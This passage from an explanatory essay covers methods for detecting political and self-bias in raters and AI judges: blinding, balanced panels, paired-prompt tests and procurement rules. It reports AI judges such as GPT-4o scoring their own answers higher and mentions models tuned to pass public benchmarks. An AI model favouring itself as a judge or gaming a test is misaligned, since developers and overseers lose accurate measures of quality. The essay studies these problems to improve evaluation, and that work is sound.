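In one of their illustrations, b is 0.8, the self-bias is 0.25 and leniency is zero. If two answers each have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

They applied this to 5,364 answers from nine models, which also served as the judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores would predict, and favoured models from the same family. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and the small Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the method works with any judge whose answers people have also scored.

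The method relies on the human scores to measure quality. If the human raters shared a dislike of GPT-4o's style, a judge that scored its answers fairly would seem to favour them. Random errors in the human scores can also create an apparent self-bias. Suppose a fair judge's own answers are 0.2 points better on average, but half the variation in human scores is noise. The regression would then give the human scores only half their true weight, and the result would be an estimated self-bias of about 0.1 that doesn't exist.

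This could matter here because the three people who scored each answer had fairly low agreement after adjusting for chance (0.28, where 1 is perfect). However, they gave identical scores 81% of the time, and most answers were good, which tends to lower the chance-adjusted figure. Averaging the three scores also removes some of the noise.

Statistical correction is cheap when several raters already judge the same items. A developer that normally pays for one judgement per item would pay eight times as much for eight, although it could limit this to a small sample. The developer must also record who gave each label.

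### Hiding the information

Blinding hides information that could bias the rater. Ruth can't mark an answer down for coming from a landlords' group if she doesn't know it did. This requires no self-knowledge or effort from her.

The experiments with jurors and judges support blinding, because people who never saw the forbidden information had nothing to disregard. AI models can get a similar benefit by consulting a blinded copy of themselves.

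Blinding works when the developer can remove the information that might bias a rater and the rater doesn't need it. A party's name is easy to delete from a label and usually irrelevant to whether a summary is clear. But a rater who has to check the claim "Democrats introduced this bill" needs to know the party, and deleting words can't hide from a rater that an answer criticises rent control.

The remaining text can also reveal the hidden information. A developer can check this by asking a separate group of people to guess the party. If they are right about half the time, the blinding has probably worked. If they are right 80% of the time, the wording still reveals the party, and someone would have to rewrite the answer, which costs more and could change its quality.

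### Letting opposite slants cancel

A panel's combined ratings can be fair even if no individual rater is. Take two equally good answers about rent control, one sympathetic and one critical. If supporters of the policy choose the sympathetic answer 70% of the time and opponents choose it 30% of the time, a panel with equal numbers of each will choose it 50% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score the answers equally.

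The slants still mostly cancel when one answer is better. If fair raters would prefer the better answer 73% of the time, a panel with slants of the same strength would prefer it about 70% of the time, whichever side that answer favours. The panel slightly understates the difference in quality without favouring either side.

Equal numbers of supporters and opponents won't balance the results if one group has a stronger slant. If supporters choose the sympathetic answer 70% of the time and opponents choose it 40% of the time, it wins 55% of the comparisons. To balance them, the developer would need two opponents for every supporter, or would have to give each opponent's choice twice the weight. Matched pairs can show how strong each group's slant is.

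To build a panel with raters from both sides, the developer needs to know applicants' opinions, not whether they can set those opinions aside, and people are better at reporting their opinions than at judging their own impartiality. Applicants also have less reason to hide strong views when the developer wants people from both sides, although some might claim to be on the other side if it had more vacancies.

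The case for balanced panels depends mostly on this arithmetic, but a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still be slanted in other ways, such as by its mix of men and women. Luo and colleagues found that women were 1.04 times as likely as other raters to label a passage as agreeing that global warming is serious, almost as large an effect as the one for Republicans. The researchers advise caution about this result because women were somewhat underrepresented in the study.

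Ten characteristics with two groups each make 1,024 combinations, too many to fill with raters. But if the effects simply add together, the developer needs only the right overall number of raters from each group, not someone from every combination. It can also ignore characteristics that have little effect on the labels. For example, about 38% of the passages in the global warming study ended up with the "agree" label, so a ratio of 1.05 means a difference of about two percentage points. Raising the share of Republicans on a panel from 30% to 50% would change the result by less than half a percentage point.

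A random sample helps with characteristics nobody thought to measure. In a random sample of 400 people, the share with any trait will usually be within five percentage points of its share in the population. But people who accept rating work aren't a random sample, and a sample that matches the population will also reproduce the views of its majority.

A panel also can't balance a leaning that nearly everyone shares. If almost all raters prefer longer answers, there is hardly anyone to recruit from the other side. The developer would have to use another method, such as matched pairs of answers that give the same information at two lengths.

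### Testing the finished model

A developer can also test the chatbot, rather than the raters who helped to train it, to see whether it treats both sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair take opposing political perspectives and ask for help with, for example, a persuasive essay, a funny story or an assessment of the evidence.

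Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence for both sides. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also recorded whether replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused to help.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
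|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

A system prompt is a set of instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation starts. Claude's included an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that these prompts can noticeably affect the results. GPT-5's lower score might therefore partly reflect its lack of a system prompt, although Gemini had none either and scored highest.

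Asking Claude whether it is neutral would reveal much less, because Anthropic has trained it on statements such as "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible".

Using one of the tested models as the grader is a weakness, so Anthropic had other models grade some of the replies. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed only 85% of the time. The AI graders were therefore consistent, but models with similar training could share a bias.

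Disagreements between graders are informative too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude failed it. The graders seem to have applied different standards of even-handedness, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either was biased towards a party.

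The published scores also don't show which side each model favoured. If a score of 94% means that about 80 of the 1,350 pairs were uneven, those pairs could be split equally between left and right or all favour one side. That difference matters more than the score to a developer worried about political slant.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a different test, based on realistic, open-ended conversations. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI said its testing found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's results, because a model can improve on its predecessors and still trail its competitors.

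Developers have commercial reasons to publish good results. Roytburg (2025) points out in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that Anthropic released its scores while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" and a White House adviser was accusing the company of promoting liberal ideology. Anthropic did publish its prompts and grading instructions, so critics can repeat the test or change it.

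### Asking both sides whether an answer is fair

Anthropic's test treats a model as fair if it gives both sides similar help. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes asking people on both sides. Under Stray's standard, "maximum equal approval", an answer to a controversial question is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible.

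Suppose 90% of rent control supporters but only 40% of opponents approve of one answer, while 65% of each group approve of another. Both answers average 65% approval, but Stray's rule selects the second.

Stray rejects the simpler idea that a chatbot should never influence anyone's politics. A developer could train a chatbot to have no average effect on how people vote, but the chatbot might achieve this by hiding good arguments or even lying to stop people from changing their minds. Requiring accuracy isn't enough either, because a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

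The proposal suits partisan raters well. Ruth doesn't have to put her politics aside, because her job is to say whether the answer represents her side fairly. The developer gets a neutral standard from partisan raters, much as with a balanced panel.

However, the two sides' approval rates will rarely be exactly equal, so someone has to decide whether an answer with 75% approval from one side and 68% from the other is better than one with 65% from both. With 100 people from each side, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points. Surveying this many people about every answer would be expensive, so a developer would probably use the method to check a sample of answers or to train a model that predicts approval.

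People could also withhold approval strategically to pull the answer towards their side. An answer can represent both sides fairly and still be wrong about a fact, so a developer would need to check accuracy separately. Stray accepts that the process won't always give an ideal result and presents it as a default for cases where nobody has better information.

### Does the US government ask for tests?

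American federal agencies face a similar choice when they buy AI models, between accepting a vendor's account of its model and testing the model themselves. A July 2025 executive order required them to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The guidance that followed, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), relies mainly on what vendors report.

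Agencies must request at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, resources for users and a way for users to send feedback (a general inbox is enough). The summary often includes test scores, but the guidance doesn't require a bias test. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations, for which the guidance gives the example of pairs of political prompts. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) made the guidance mandatory purchasing policy for the whole department.

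*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves without requiring an independent evaluation. Hickok's organisation had lobbied for independent evaluations, but the criticism fits the text of the guidance. A vendor's test results are more informative than a promise, because they describe behaviour and someone else might be able to repeat the test. But the vendor can choose which test to run and which results to show.

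The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal contracts, has since gone further with a new contract clause. It lets the government run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer accurately and objectively, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

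The clause gives the government a right to test but doesn't require it to. An agency could still buy a model based on the vendor's documents without running its own tests.

### Keeping the test secret

Any test becomes less useful once people know what is in it. A rater who learns that changing the senator's party is a test will score both versions alike, and may still mark down the other side's answers in ordinary work. Hickok warns that developers can similarly tune a model to do well on a public benchmark. Anthropic published its prompts, which makes its test easier to criticise but also easier to train for.

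GSA's drafts dealt with this by keeping the tests private. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government use its own benchmarks without having to disclose them. But a vendor can't object that a test is slanted without seeing it. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a compromise in the June draft, under which the tests would be unannounced and the government would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as a reason to act against a vendor.

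A developer could do the same with its raters by keeping a large stock of pairs, using each only a few times and retiring any that raters begin to discuss. If it wanted to dismiss a rater over the results, it could show them the pairs they had failed and then replace those pairs.

### Asking about politics

Balanced panels require the developer to know its raters' politics, which raises legal and privacy problems. The rules depend on where the raters live. European data protection law gives political opinions special protection, and some American states limit how employers may treat workers because of their politics. OpenAI found that it couldn't legally choose its early contractors by demographic group.

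Matched pairs and statistical correction don't require anyone to state their politics, but they still carry a privacy risk. A record showing that a rater favoured Democrats in 60 of 85 pairs reveals something about that person's views, and a leak could harm the rater. A developer could reduce the risk by storing the results under code numbers and using the results to adjust the weight of each rater's choices, not to decide whom to hire. If the developer needs to know only whether the whole group leans, it can delete the individual results after adding them up.

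### Who decides what is neutral?

Each of these methods depends on someone's idea of a fair result. Whoever writes a matched pair decides that its two versions are equally good. Luo and colleagues used the judgement of a typical worker, Anthropic looked for equal depth and quality, and Stray would count approval from each side. Anthropic says there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

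These standards can conflict when the evidence favours one side. If one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they don't, equally persuasive replies would be even-handed but misleading. A developer that trained its chatbot to pass a test of equal treatment would need to leave such questions out, and so would have to decide which questions are settled.

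GSA's clause shows that a vendor could face three different official standards in one year without changing its model. The March draft banned manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The June draft kept the ban but dropped the example. The final version removed most of the language about unbiased AI principles, but it still lets the government test for any other factors it chooses.

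A rater can promise to be impartial without stating what she means by it, so Ruth and her recruiter could agree that she should be fair but mean different things by "fair". A developer that uses a test has to write the standard down, at least as test items. It can then ask people from both sides which items they consider unfair, and remove or rewrite those items before using the results to judge anyone.
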